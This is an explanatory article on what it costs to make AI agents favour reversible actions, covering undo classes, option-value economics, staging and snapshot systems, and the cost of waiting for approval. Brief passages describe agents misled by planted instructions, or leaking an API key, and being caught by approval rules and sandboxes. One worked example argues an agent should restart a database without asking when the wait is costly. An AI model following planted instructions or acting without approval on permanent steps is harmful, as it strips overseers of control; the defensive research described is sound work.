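# What It Costs When AI Agents Prefer Reversible Actions

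## What an agent does differently when it prefers reversible actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, acts on someone's behalf by editing files, running commands, sending messages or buying things. Some of these actions are easy to undo, while others are permanent. A reversibility-preferring policy is a rule that makes the agent choose, prepare or wait for a reversible option before it takes an irreversible action. Deployers, the people and organisations that run agents, adopt such rules because agents make mistakes. Following the rules takes computing power, time and human attention, and a deployer who thinks it takes too much can usually switch them off.

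Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete any files in a shared folder that have gone unopened for two years, and then to email the team. An agent with no preference for reversible actions lists the folder's contents, picks out 400 files, permanently deletes them and emails twelve people, all in perhaps two minutes. If one of those files was the only signed copy of a lease, it can't be recovered.

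With the preference, the same agent finds the 400 files and moves them to a holding folder that empties itself after thirty days. Until then, anyone who needs the lease can move it back. The agent saves the email as a draft and asks the manager for permission to send it. She is in a meeting and answers forty minutes later. The company pays to store files it probably doesn't want, the team hears later than it could have, and the manager spends a minute on a request she was almost certain to approve.

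### Agents, tool calls and classes of action

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use "agent" to mean a language-model system that carries out multi-step plans with visible effects on the world. This excludes chatbots that only talk. Each step is a tool call. The model writes a structured request, such as "delete" followed by a file name, and the surrounding program executes it. The program can always cut the model's working text back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world, and how much it can restore depends on which actions the agent has taken. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by how far their effects can be undone.

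| Class | Effect on the outside world | Example | Cost of a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (read-only) | None | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, then deleting it | The inverse step, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee | Always above zero |
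| Irreversible | No remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Deleting unique data that has no backup | No payment is enough |

The top row's name, "idempotent", is slightly misleading. Programmers normally use the word for any action that has the same effect when repeated, which includes deleting a file. Zhai and colleagues use it only for actions that change nothing outside the agent, so "read-only" is the safer term.

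Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is compensable or irreversible. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter classification suits someone setting a policy on caution, because a correction doesn't erase what the recipient learned from the first email.

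For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or its user can restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. Their tests show that an apparent undo can easily fall short. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy of the whole file wiped out the colleague's work every time. A merging procedure kept the colleague's edit if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits touched the same line. Whether closing a browser tab is reversible can depend on the browser. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. *POLAR* (2026) accordingly treats reversibility as a matter of degree and scores each proposed tool call before it runs.

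Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the number of read-only and reversible tools available for the task divided by the total number of tools available. Suppose the clean-up agent has eight tools. Three read-only tools let it list a folder, read a file and look up when someone last opened a file. Three reversible tools let it create a folder, move a file and save a draft. The other two let it send an email and permanently delete a file. Six of the eight are read-only or reversible, so ρ = 6/8 = 0.75. The dispute about email doesn't affect ρ, because the numerator excludes both compensable and irreversible tools.

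The ratio is based on which tools are available, regardless of how often the agent uses each one, and this limits its use for estimating costs. In the careless run above, the agent made one listing, 400 permanent deletions and one email, so only one of its 402 calls was read-only or reversible. In the careful run, it made a listing, created a folder, moved 400 files, saved a draft and sent an email, so 403 of its 404 calls were read-only or reversible. Both runs have the same ρ of 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer from the ratio that a run of n steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs, which would be 101 for the careful run, but that run contains only one. Their inference holds only if the agent uses all the tools about equally often, and a policy of preferring reversible actions is designed to make it use the irreversible ones less.

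A count of real tools points to a further weakness. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They labelled 62% as having no effect on the outside world and 6% as restorable, for a combined ratio of 0.68, so most of that ratio comes from tools that only read. Of the 203 tools that change something, only 31 (15%) were restorable and 115 (57%) were irreversible. These are draft labels, and they probably overstate how many tools are restorable. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31 labelled restorable in the draft, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and put only two in that class.

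### Four moves

Once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action that turns out to be wrong, even a more capable model can't avoid the resulting loss. But a policy can change which action the agent takes and when, and it has four ways to do so.

The agent can **replace** the action with one that can be undone. The clean-up agent moves files instead of deleting them, and a travel-booking agent buys the refundable fare. The substitute tends to cost more or do a little less.

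The agent can **stage** the action by holding the changes in a separate copy or a queue until someone or something accepts them. This acceptance is called the commit. The simplest example of staging is an email draft, and the most elaborate systems copy an entire machine so that the agent can work on the copy.

It can **wait**, as it does during the thirty days in the holding folder, when the owner of the lease may turn up. Waiting can itself be irreversible, even though it looks safe, if an offer lapses or a deadline passes.

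Or it can **ask**, by sending a confirmation request and pausing until a person answers.

Working policies combine these. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should act freely when it only reads, and act and then notify someone when the change is restorable. For a compensable action, it should ask or draw on a budget approved in advance. It should ask every time when recovery would need a person or an outside process, and never take an irreversible action on its own authority. A similar rule appears in a third-party copy of the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The section *Executing actions with care* says the agent may edit local files and run tests freely but should check with the user before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect shared systems, because "The cost of pausing to confirm is low" and an unwanted action can do a lot of harm. That is plausible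 for a single pause, but the delays add up for a deployer, and many come before actions nobody would have objected to.

### Why anyone would accept the cost

The standard argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. Building is final, but land left alone can still be built on later. If the decision-maker will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of average benefits leaves out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents the argument as a two-period problem, and the choice about the old files has the same form.

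Suppose, with invented figures, that deleting the 400 files saves $5 of storage this month and $40 over all later months. There is a one in ten chance that someone needs a file worth $200, and a month is long enough to find out. Deleting now yields a certain $45, while keeping the files forever yields $20 on average, so an agent that had to choose between them today would delete. But the agent can also hold the files for a month and then decide. One time in ten the company keeps a file worth $200, and nine times in ten it deletes the files and saves $40. Waiting therefore yields $20 + $36 = $56 on average, which is $11 more than deleting now.

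The option value is the gain from deciding after the news arrives instead of on averages beforehand:

option value = E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

E[ ] is the average over what might happen, and "keep" and "delete" are the benefits in the later period. In the example, the difference is $56 − $40 = $16. It can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information and choose the option with the higher average benefit.

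The $16 is also the most the agent should pay for a month of flexibility. If storage for the month cost $20, the agent should delete the files at once. If the chance that anyone needs a file were one in a hundred, the option value would fall to $1.60, and even $5 for storage would be too much. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, finds a similar limit for a factory that costs $800 and makes one item a year. The item sells for $100 now, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so flexibility is worth $86. But if the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the revenue it would lose by waiting outweighs the value of learning next year's price. Arrow and Fisher concluded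 that efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction" of the risky activity, which is much weaker than a ban.

The argument also has conditions that agent policies can fail to meet. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and the decision is still open when the information arrives. If nobody looks in a holding folder during its thirty days, the company learns nothing and still bears the expense of keeping the files. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook on appraising public projects, adds that the size of the gain is an empirical matter. It cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions about option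 value need modifying when the choice is about how much to do rather than whether to act, as it is for an agent that could delete only the fifty oldest files.

Some direct evidence suggests that reversibility helps agents when users change their minds. Zhai and colleagues ran simulated planning tasks in which a user revised the request halfway through, and a second model graded the result from 1 to 5. They compared an agent that undid the conflicting step and replanned with one that knew about the revision from the start. When every tool was read-only or reversible, the replanning agent scored 0.19 points lower. When a quarter or more of the tools were neither, it scored 0.44 to 0.77 points lower, though the gap did not widen steadily as the share of reversible tools fell. Because the tools were simulated, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

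### What a cost estimate compares

The cost of a precaution is the difference between an agent's performance with it and the same agent's performance on the same tasks without it. Records of real use, such as the millions of interactions behind Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), can show how much freedom people give their agents. But people who remove the checks may also be more experienced or doing less delicate work, so a difference in speed between them and everyone else is not the cost of the checks.

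Waghmare and Sufi come closer to the right comparison by applying several approval rules to one set of recorded runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. With no rule, the agent would not have paused in any of the 1,209 runs that involved no attack. A rule requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 pauses in these runs, and a rule requiring approval for any action that writes would have produced 1,895. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, 312 would have gone through without a pause under the high-severity rule and 118 under the write rule. In 29 other runs, an attacker's planted instructions had worked and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The high-severity rule would have paused 9 of these actions and the write rule 18. The method counts only pauses, so it cannot show how long a person would have taken to answer or what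 the agent would have done after a refusal.

The accidents in the unprotected runs count in the precaution's favor, as harm that it prevents. Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on how this benefit compares with its drawbacks, which are of several kinds.

| Cost | What it consists of | In the clean-up job |
|---|---|---|
| Machine overhead | Extra storage, copies, saved states and model steps | A month of storage for 400 files, and a few more tool calls |
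| Delay | Value lost because an action happens later than it could have | The team hears forty minutes late |
| Human time | Reading and answering confirmation requests | The manager's minute |
| Lost attention | Habituation: people look less closely at a warning they see again and again | After many such requests, she approves without reading |
| False blocks | A check stops a harmless action | A filter holds back the email because it has twelve recipients |
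| Caution switched off | The deployer turns on bypass mode, in which the agent acts without any confirmation request | Next month the agent deletes the files outright |

A deployer can measure the machine overhead, delay and human time that each run adds from timings and bills. Lost attention is harder to see, because approving a request without reading it still takes a few seconds and leaves an approval in the log. Switching caution off appears to improve every other line of the table, but it removes protection, and the deployer sees the effect only when the agent next makes a mistake.

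## Measuring the overhead of staging, snapshots and rollback

Machine overhead is the easiest kind of overhead to measure. Measurements that several groups published in 2026 suggest that keeping an agent's changes in a separate copy can have almost no effect on speed, and that a snapshot takes between a hundredth of a second and several seconds. Waiting for approvals, redoing lost work and writing the code that undoes each tool's actions can take far more time and effort, and the benchmarks cover these unevenly.

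### How staging works

Staging begins with a shadow copy, a private view of the files in which the agent sees its own changes while everyone else still sees the originals. Copying everything in advance would be slow, so an efficient design copies a file only when the agent first changes it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that does this with three parts. A store holds the contents of changed files, a map in memory records where each file's current contents are, and a journal lists every change in order. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it absent in the map and leaves the original on the disk. When the agent renames a large file, YoloFS updates the map without copying the contents.

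Emails, payments and other outgoing actions need a queue, because a copy of the files cannot contain them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system in which each queue entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results the content draws on, and whether the agent has permission to send it. Each entry also has a key that prevents it from being sent twice after a crash.

In the next step, validation, a program or a person examines the staged changes and queued messages together, which can reveal a problem that no single action shows. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain an API key (a password that one program uses with another), summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is routine, but the message may pass on the key. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs, so it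 can block the message even if the agent has reworded or encoded what it read.

The process ends with either a commit, which moves the accepted changes into the real files and releases the queued messages, or an abort, which discards both. YoloFS lets only the user commit, so an agent cannot accept its own work.

Some outgoing actions can't wait in a queue, because the agent needs the answer before it can continue. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. Their system, Atomix, handles the job as follows:

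1. It lets the reservations run at once, so that the agent receives the providers' real confirmations, and it records how to cancel each one.
2. It holds the email and gives the agent a placeholder reply, which says that the message is in the queue.
3. When the agent has finished, Atomix seals the transaction, meaning the group of actions that must succeed or fail together. Nothing can join the group after that.
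4. It waits until no earlier job on the same bookings is still unfinished, and checks that nobody has changed the data the agent relied on.
5. If all is well, it sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

After an abort, nobody has seen the email, but the hotel has seen a booking appear and vanish, and the traveller owes a cancellation fee. Atomix could limit the loss but not remove it, because the booking was compensable rather than reversible.

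### The effect on file speed

The design of a shadow copy strongly affects how much it slows down work on files. Zhong and colleagues read and wrote a one-gigabyte staged file in small pieces and compared the speed with Ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath. They ran the same test on OverlayFS, a standard Linux component that stacks a writable layer over read-only files, and on BranchFS, a research system for agents.

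| Operation | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in order, from disk | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Reading in order, from memory | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Writing in order | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Reading at random, from disk | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Reading at random, from memory | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Writing at random | −1% | −12% | −84% |

Ext4's own speeds varied by 1% to 6%, depending on the operation, and none of the YoloFS differences is larger than that variation.

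Frequent snapshots widen the gap because OverlayFS and BranchFS add a layer for each snapshot and may have to search all the layers to find a file. OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS keeps only the current map in memory and leaves the history in the journal, so its file operations did not slow down as snapshots accumulated.

The team also replayed a developer's work on the Linux kernel, rebuilding after each of several changes. YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4 until the end, when it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build, and a bug then stopped it from going further. Deployers would hardly notice the delay from staging with YoloFS, but if they tried only BranchFS, they might reasonably decide that staging was too slow to use.

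YoloFS achieves this speed by running inside the Linux kernel, so it works only on Linux. Cordon also runs on macOS, but it copies the working folder for each command, so the delay before a command starts grows with the folder's size. To limit the delay, Cordon leaves some folders that change often, such as version history and installed packages, out of the copy.

### Whole tasks, with approvals and faults

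Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model to answer, so file speed is a poor predictor of how long a whole task takes. Chen and colleagues ran 45 multi-step workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. The average workflow took 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.35 seconds (22.7% longer) when every request was approved, 23.64 seconds (7.5% less) when risky work was rejected, and 31.12 seconds with a mix of approvals and rejections.

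All 45 workflows contained a harmful step, such as deleting many files or sending out a message derived from a secret. The unprotected agent carried out all of these steps, and Cordon intercepted them all. Rejection saved time because it stopped the risky work before the agent had done the remaining steps. A deployer whose agent does mostly harmless work can't expect that saving, since most rejections would be false blocks.

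The 22.7% increase comes from waiting for approval. Chen and colleagues found that, excluding this wait, runs with Cordon were 24.6% to 27.9% faster than unprotected ones. That implies 18 to 19 seconds of work in the approve-everything setting, plus 12 to 13 seconds of waiting for an average of one approval per workflow. Chen and colleagues don't say whether a person or a script gave the approvals, or what determined the delay, so the 22.7% figure can't predict the slowdown in a real deployment. An instant automatic reply would have removed the increase, and a busy human approver could have added forty minutes.

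The faster working time should also be interpreted with care, because the agent did different amounts of work in the two sets of runs. Even with every request approved, it made 119 calls to the model across the 45 workflows with Cordon, compared with 162 without it. The time Cordon spent on its own bookkeeping is a better guide to ordinary use. This was 22% to 23% of the total time excluding the wait, or about four seconds per workflow. If a harmless task needed the same bookkeeping and saved nothing elsewhere, it would take about a sixth longer. This estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues tested harmless tasks for correctness, not speed. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% both ways.

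Atomix does less checking, since it leaves checks on the content of an action to other programs, and its overhead is tiny. Mohammadi and colleagues measured 7.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) per step with Atomix and 0.8 without it. The fastest tools they consider take 50 milliseconds, so Atomix adds at most about 0.015% to a call. In a fault-free test on τ-bench, the run took 163.9 seconds with Atomix and 171.2 without it. Nothing in the design would make a fault-free run faster, so the difference is probably due to chance.

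To measure the benefit of this small overhead, the team made tool calls fail at random and counted the tasks that the agent completed with no duplicate or leftover effects. They compared Atomix with an agent that had no protection and with several recovery methods, including checkpoint and replay, which restores a saved state and runs the later steps again.

| Faults | Tasks | Atomix | Checkpoint and replay | No protection |
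|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% of calls, independently | 30 | 73% | 63% | 27% |
| 30% of calls, independently | 30 | 57% | 53% | 0% |
| About 12% of calls, in bursts of three | 30 | 67% | 57% | 60% |

When 30% of calls failed, every other method fell to between 0% and 7%. Atomix's lead over checkpoint and replay was one task out of 30, too small to be evidence of a real difference. The team chose the 30% rate as a stress test and does not present it as typical of real tools. When faults came in bursts, each task had fewer separate episodes of failure, and the unprotected agent did almost as well as the one with Atomix. A deployer whose tools rarely fail, or fail all at once during an outage, should expect a much smaller benefit than the 30% row shows.

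Atomix did better than checkpoint and replay at holding back irreversible actions. In 500 trials where no email should have been sent, Atomix sent none. Checkpoint and replay sent 200, because it repeated calls that had already taken effect, and the unprotected agent sent all 500. Atomix also delivered all 500 legitimate emails.

### The time a snapshot takes

If a rollback restores only files, a program that is still running may have data in memory about files that no longer exist, which can cause errors. Some systems therefore save running programs along with the files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with two existing sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, on the same server. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can work without affecting the rest of the computer. The test agent repaired software by exploring several solutions and returning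 to an earlier state whenever it abandoned one. Runs averaged 26.4 snapshots and 27.8 rollbacks.

| Sandbox | Time per snapshot | Time per rollback | Share of run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | 46.3% |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | 41.5% |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1–2% |

E2B and CubeSandbox pause the agent while they take a snapshot of its whole virtual machine, even though in an average step the agent changed only 12.2% of the memory its programs were using and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files, puts an empty one on top, and keeps a paused duplicate of the agent's process that shares all unchanged memory with the original. This takes 10.83 milliseconds but doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the model's answer. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to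 the old file layers and starts a new process from the paused duplicate. If it has already deleted the duplicate to free memory, it restores the process from a saved image, which takes 9.29 milliseconds.

An agent that works through a task in sequence rolls back far less often than this one did. At the speeds in the table, 26 snapshots and no rollbacks would still take about 22 seconds in CubeSandbox and 28 seconds in E2B. A user who wants a snapshot after every step would notice this delay on a short task but not on an hour-long one.

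A fast rollback can also depend on work done earlier. Chen and colleagues scripted five ways for an agent to damage a project and undid each one three times with Cordon and three times with Git, the usual tool for keeping versions of code. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes, and allowed the work to resume in all 15 trials. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds but left a median of 73 unwanted differences, because Git does not track every file, and the work could not resume in any trial. With a clean-up command added, the work could resume in 12 of 15 trials. But the whole sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and between 100 and 111 with Git. Cordon does most of its work before anything goes wrong, by tracking each change, so it adds overhead even to runs that never fail.

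### When a snapshot pays for itself

Frequent snapshots take more time but leave less work to redo after a failure. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, gave the classic rule for balancing the two. Suppose that a snapshot takes C seconds, that the system takes one every T seconds, and that a failure happens every M seconds on average. Snapshots then use up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two snapshots, so redoing the lost work uses up a share T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

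T = √(2CM)

If a snapshot takes 4.41 seconds and there is one failure an hour, the best interval between snapshots is √(2 × 4.41 × 3,600) ≈ 178 seconds, or about three minutes.

This reasoning assumes that redoing work takes as long as doing it the first time. Akewar and Ranjan (2026) tested this assumption in *RippleCP*. They had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, work through 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. Each task took three or four large steps.

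They created two branches at a chosen point in each run, one with a snapshot at that point and one without. They forced both branches to fail at the same later step, let each recover from the most recent state it had, and measured how long the agent took to finish. They did this at an early and a late point in every task and repeated each comparison two or three times, for a total of 53 pairs. The main results cover the ten tasks the agent solved.

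| Snapshot | Recovery with it | Recovery without it | Net saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100.8 s | 200.8 s | 100.0 s | 72.4 to 131.1 s |
| Second, one step later | 100.6 s | 99.5 s | −1.1 s | −9.5 to 8.4 s |

The times in the "with it" column include the 4.41 seconds that it took to make the snapshot.

The first snapshot protected 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100.0 seconds by sparing the agent from starting over. The second protected a further 41.8 seconds of work but saved no additional time, although an elapsed-time rule like Young's would value it at the full 41.8 seconds. A recovering agent works out afresh what to do instead of replaying its earlier steps, and this took about 100 seconds whether it restarted after the first step or the second. The distribution of work within the tasks also contributed to the result, since the first step contained 74% of the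 original work.

All the branches failed because the researchers made them fail. In real use a deployer pays for every snapshot and benefits only when something goes wrong. The 100.0 seconds is what remains after subtracting the cost of the snapshot, so the saving before that cost is 104.4 seconds. If a run fails with probability p, the average gain from the first snapshot is

p × 104.4 − 4.41 seconds

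which is positive when p is above 4.41/104.4, or about 4.2%. The ends of the 95% interval put the break-even point between 3.3% and 5.7%. If one run in ten fails, the snapshot saves about six seconds per run on average, and if one in a hundred fails, it wastes more than three. The second snapshot saved only 3.3 seconds before its cost, so on these figures it would not pay even if failure were certain.

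If faster snapshots brought the same recovery savings, the break-even point would fall to about 1% in E2B, where a snapshot takes about 1.07 seconds, and to about 0.01% in DeltaBox, where one takes 10.83 milliseconds. At DeltaBox's speed, there would be little reason to limit snapshots. Nobody has yet tested whether the savings would be the same in either system.

The study used a small sample of 12 tasks from three software projects, with one agent and one model. Akewar and Ranjan point out that each task was roughly one resource-intensive step followed by checking. A job with several such steps, such as a long software build, might well benefit from later snapshots.

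The break-even point also applies only to failures that an agent can repair by doing the work again. If the clean-up agent has permanently deleted the only signed copy of a lease, starting over won't bring it back. A snapshot taken before the deletion is worth as much as the lease, so a risk far below 4% would justify 4.41 seconds of machine time.

### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

Someone has to describe each tool to a staging system before it can protect anything. Atomix needs an adapter for every tool, a short piece of code that lists the resources the tool accesses, classifies its effects and, where possible, defines how to undo them. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote 20 adapters averaging about 17 lines each. Dong and colleagues needed between about 500 and 2,200 lines to connect DeltaBox to an existing agent system.

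The adapter code is short, but mistakes in it can remove the protection. Mohammadi and colleagues put deliberate errors into their adapters and ran 200 trials of each. An adapter that named too few resources let through 66 conflicting changes. Putting an action in the wrong class released 17 irreversible actions, and a missing undo handler left 35 permanent effects, though Atomix raised an alert in that case. Naming too many resources only made agents wait for each other more often. In the email test, misclassifying the email let out 300 of the 500 unwanted messages. Correct labels are hard to get, as Sufi's review of draft tool labels showed. Some actions also have no general undo; Atomix, for example, has none for clicks on a web page.

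Saved states take up storage and memory. The snapshots that Akewar and Ranjan stored averaged 14 megabytes after compression, which is trivial for one task but adds up over thousands. DeltaBox keeps paused duplicates in memory, and with no limit on them, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox can skip the snapshot after a step that only reads, and such steps made up 77% of the total in one test. Skipping snapshots makes a later rollback slower, because the agent has to repeat the steps that had no snapshot. Dong and colleagues left this option off in their main speed tests.

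A staged copy can also go out of date while the agent works on it. Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents change the same customer orders at once. Without a check for outdated information, each run produced about five conflicts, such as a change of address on an order that another agent had just cancelled. The check prevented these conflicts, but an agent with outdated information had to abandon its work and start again. Starting again took little time in the test, where planning was a brief pause or one call to a small model. An agent that had spent twenty minutes on a plan would lose most of that time.

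The alternative is to lock the data so that only one agent can change it at a time, which makes the others wait. The average wait was 112 milliseconds when the four agents took turns under such a lock. It reached 2.4 seconds per task with 64 agents under a single lock, even though they were all working on different orders.

Someone also has to read the staged changes before the commit. YoloFS prompts the user less often during the work but moves part of the reading to the end. Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed or overwrote files. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent what had changed, and in eight tasks the agent noticed the damage and rolled it back. In the other three it mistook the damage for a normal result, so only the user's final review could keep the damage from being committed. The study did not measure how long such a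 review takes or how often people would catch the damage.

Some effects can't be rolled back. An agent can't unread a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before it allows access to sensitive files. This precaution addresses the kind of leak described in some of the 290 public incident reports that YoloFS's designers collected. DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox, so it can't undo a change to a database elsewhere. Cordon either refuses tools whose effects it can't observe or records that they have acted outside its control.

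Even a well-designed queue can leave a transaction partly complete at commit. If a transaction contains an email and a payment, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the email goes out and the payment then fails permanently, Atomix can report what happened, but it can't recall the email.

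## Estimating what is lost when the agent waits

Staging and snapshots can take well under a second, but an action waiting for approval can lose value for hours. The loss depends on what is happening outside the agent in the meantime. A forty-minute delay to the clean-up agent's email does almost no harm, but the same delay might cost thousands of dollars if it holds up a repair during an outage, or lose the whole contract if it holds up a bid with a deadline.

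### Three shapes of delay cost

D(t) is the loss from delaying an action by time t. In most practical cases, it follows one of three patterns or a mixture of them.

| Shape | Typical case | Average cost of waiting | What the deployer has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss | An outage | c × t | c, the loss per minute |
| Cliff | A deadline, or the last ticket | V × the chance that the answer comes too late | V, the value of the lost chance, and how often answers are late |
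| Drift | A moving price | n × m × t | n, the number of units, and m, the average price rise per unit of time |

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose an online shop is down and losing a steady $300 a minute. An agent concludes that restarting the database should fix the fault and asks an engineer for permission. She answers after 40 minutes, so the delay costs $12,000.

The value of the request depends on the harm her check prevents. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the restart would destroy $200,000 worth of orders, and that she would notice the danger in 80% of those cases. Her check is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $3,200 on average. If waiting costs $300 a minute, it is worth waiting up to about 11 minutes for her answer. If she usually takes 40 minutes, the agent should restart the database without asking, or the deployer should find someone who answers faster.

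As an example of a cliff, suppose an agent finds the last seat on a flight for $300, and the next suitable flight costs $520. The airline will hold the seat for an hour, so a delay costs nothing if approval arrives within the hour and $220 if it arrives later. Suppose the manager answers after two minutes nine times out of ten, and after six hours the tenth time, because she is asleep. The expected cost of the delay is 10% of $220, or $22. An estimate based on her average response time, about 38 minutes, would put the cost at zero, because that is within the hour. The average wait is enough to estimate a steady loss, but not a cliff, where the rare long waits account for the entire cost.

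Often nobody knows when a sudden loss will occur. If the airline doesn't hold the seat, another customer may buy it at any moment. Suppose such seats take two hours to sell on average, and an unsold seat is equally likely to sell in any minute. The chance that the seat has sold after t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/120). After 40 minutes, that chance is 28% and the average loss is about $62.

Suppose an agent wants to order 500 components at $40 each, and the price is drifting up by 10 cents a day on average. Waiting three days for approval costs 500 × $0.10 × 3 = $150 on average, but the result on any one order could be very different. If the price typically moves up or down by $1 a day, and each day's movement is independent of the last, the typical movement over three days is √3 × $1, or about $1.73 per component and $866 for the order. The company might easily save $700 by waiting, or lose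 $1,000. If the price has no trend, waiting costs nothing on average, and if the price is falling, waiting saves money on average.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

If the airline sells the seat while the agent waits, the agent can't get it back, so waiting was the irreversible choice. A policy that classifies only tool calls doesn't cover this, because waiting is not a tool call. A deployer couldn't tell from any of the labels Waghmare and Sufi gave to 536 tools that an offer was about to lapse.

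The option-value argument for waiting assumes that the decision will still be open later. Economists have also studied choices, mostly about pollution, in which acting and waiting both have permanent consequences. A government that orders power stations to install filters can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless. But if it waits for better evidence, the pollution that builds up in the meantime may last for decades.

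Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which eliminating a pollutant costs $2 billion and the benefits are worth $2.5 billion on average, so an ordinary comparison favours acting now. Each ton is equally likely to do $10 or $30 of damage a year. The government can also wait ten years to learn which figure is right, then act only if the damage is high. The interest rate is 4%.

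Waiting postpones the $2 billion and gives an even chance of never having to spend it. In today's money, that is worth

$2 billion × (1 − ½ × e^(−0.04 × 10)) = $1.33 billion

Against this, Pindyck sets the damage from the extra pollution, which depends on how quickly the pollutant breaks down.

| Case | Saving from waiting | Damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the pollutant breaks down each year | $1.330bn | $1.243bn | Wait, by $0.087bn |
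| Only 1% breaks down each year | $1.330bn | $1.492bn | Act now, by $0.162bn |
| 2% breaks down, but the damage per ton will be $0 or $40 | $1.330bn | $0.824bn | Wait, by $0.506bn |
| 1% breaks down, and the damage per ton will be $0 or $40 | $1.330bn | $0.989bn | Wait, by $0.341bn |

In the second case, acting at once is better because the harm from waiting is permanent enough to outweigh the value of learning more. In the last two cases, the damage is more uncertain. The average is still $20 per ton, but waiting is much more attractive because half the time the government will discover that the pollution is harmless and keep its $2 billion. If the damage turns out to be high, the government acts anyway, and its only gain from waiting is paying later.

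The same reasoning applies to confirmation requests. If a manager would approve a booking whatever the details, waiting for approval loses time and has no benefit.

More uncertainty does not always favour waiting. Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the environment, whereas Pindyck's example has uncertainty about the cost of the damage. When the uncertainty was small, they found no simple rule, because the two kinds of irreversibility had opposing effects. When it was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately. An earlier model by the economist Charles Kolstad also had mixed results, which Pindyck (1998) summarises in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. If pollution is permanent and cutting it involves no unrecoverable spending, a society that expects to learn quickly should pollute less now. If some of the spending is unrecoverable, uncertainty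 could favour either cutting now or waiting.

So economic theory doesn't support "when in doubt, wait" as a general rule. A deployer has to compare the permanent loss from a wrong action with the permanent loss from a late one, as in the database example. This comparison matters most for requests that nobody answers, because letting them lapse is also a decision.

### Tests in which the world keeps moving

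Most tests of AI agents pause the environment while the model thinks, so they can't show what is lost by waiting. Several recent benchmarks keep the environment running, using simple video games in which a late move has an immediate and measurable effect.

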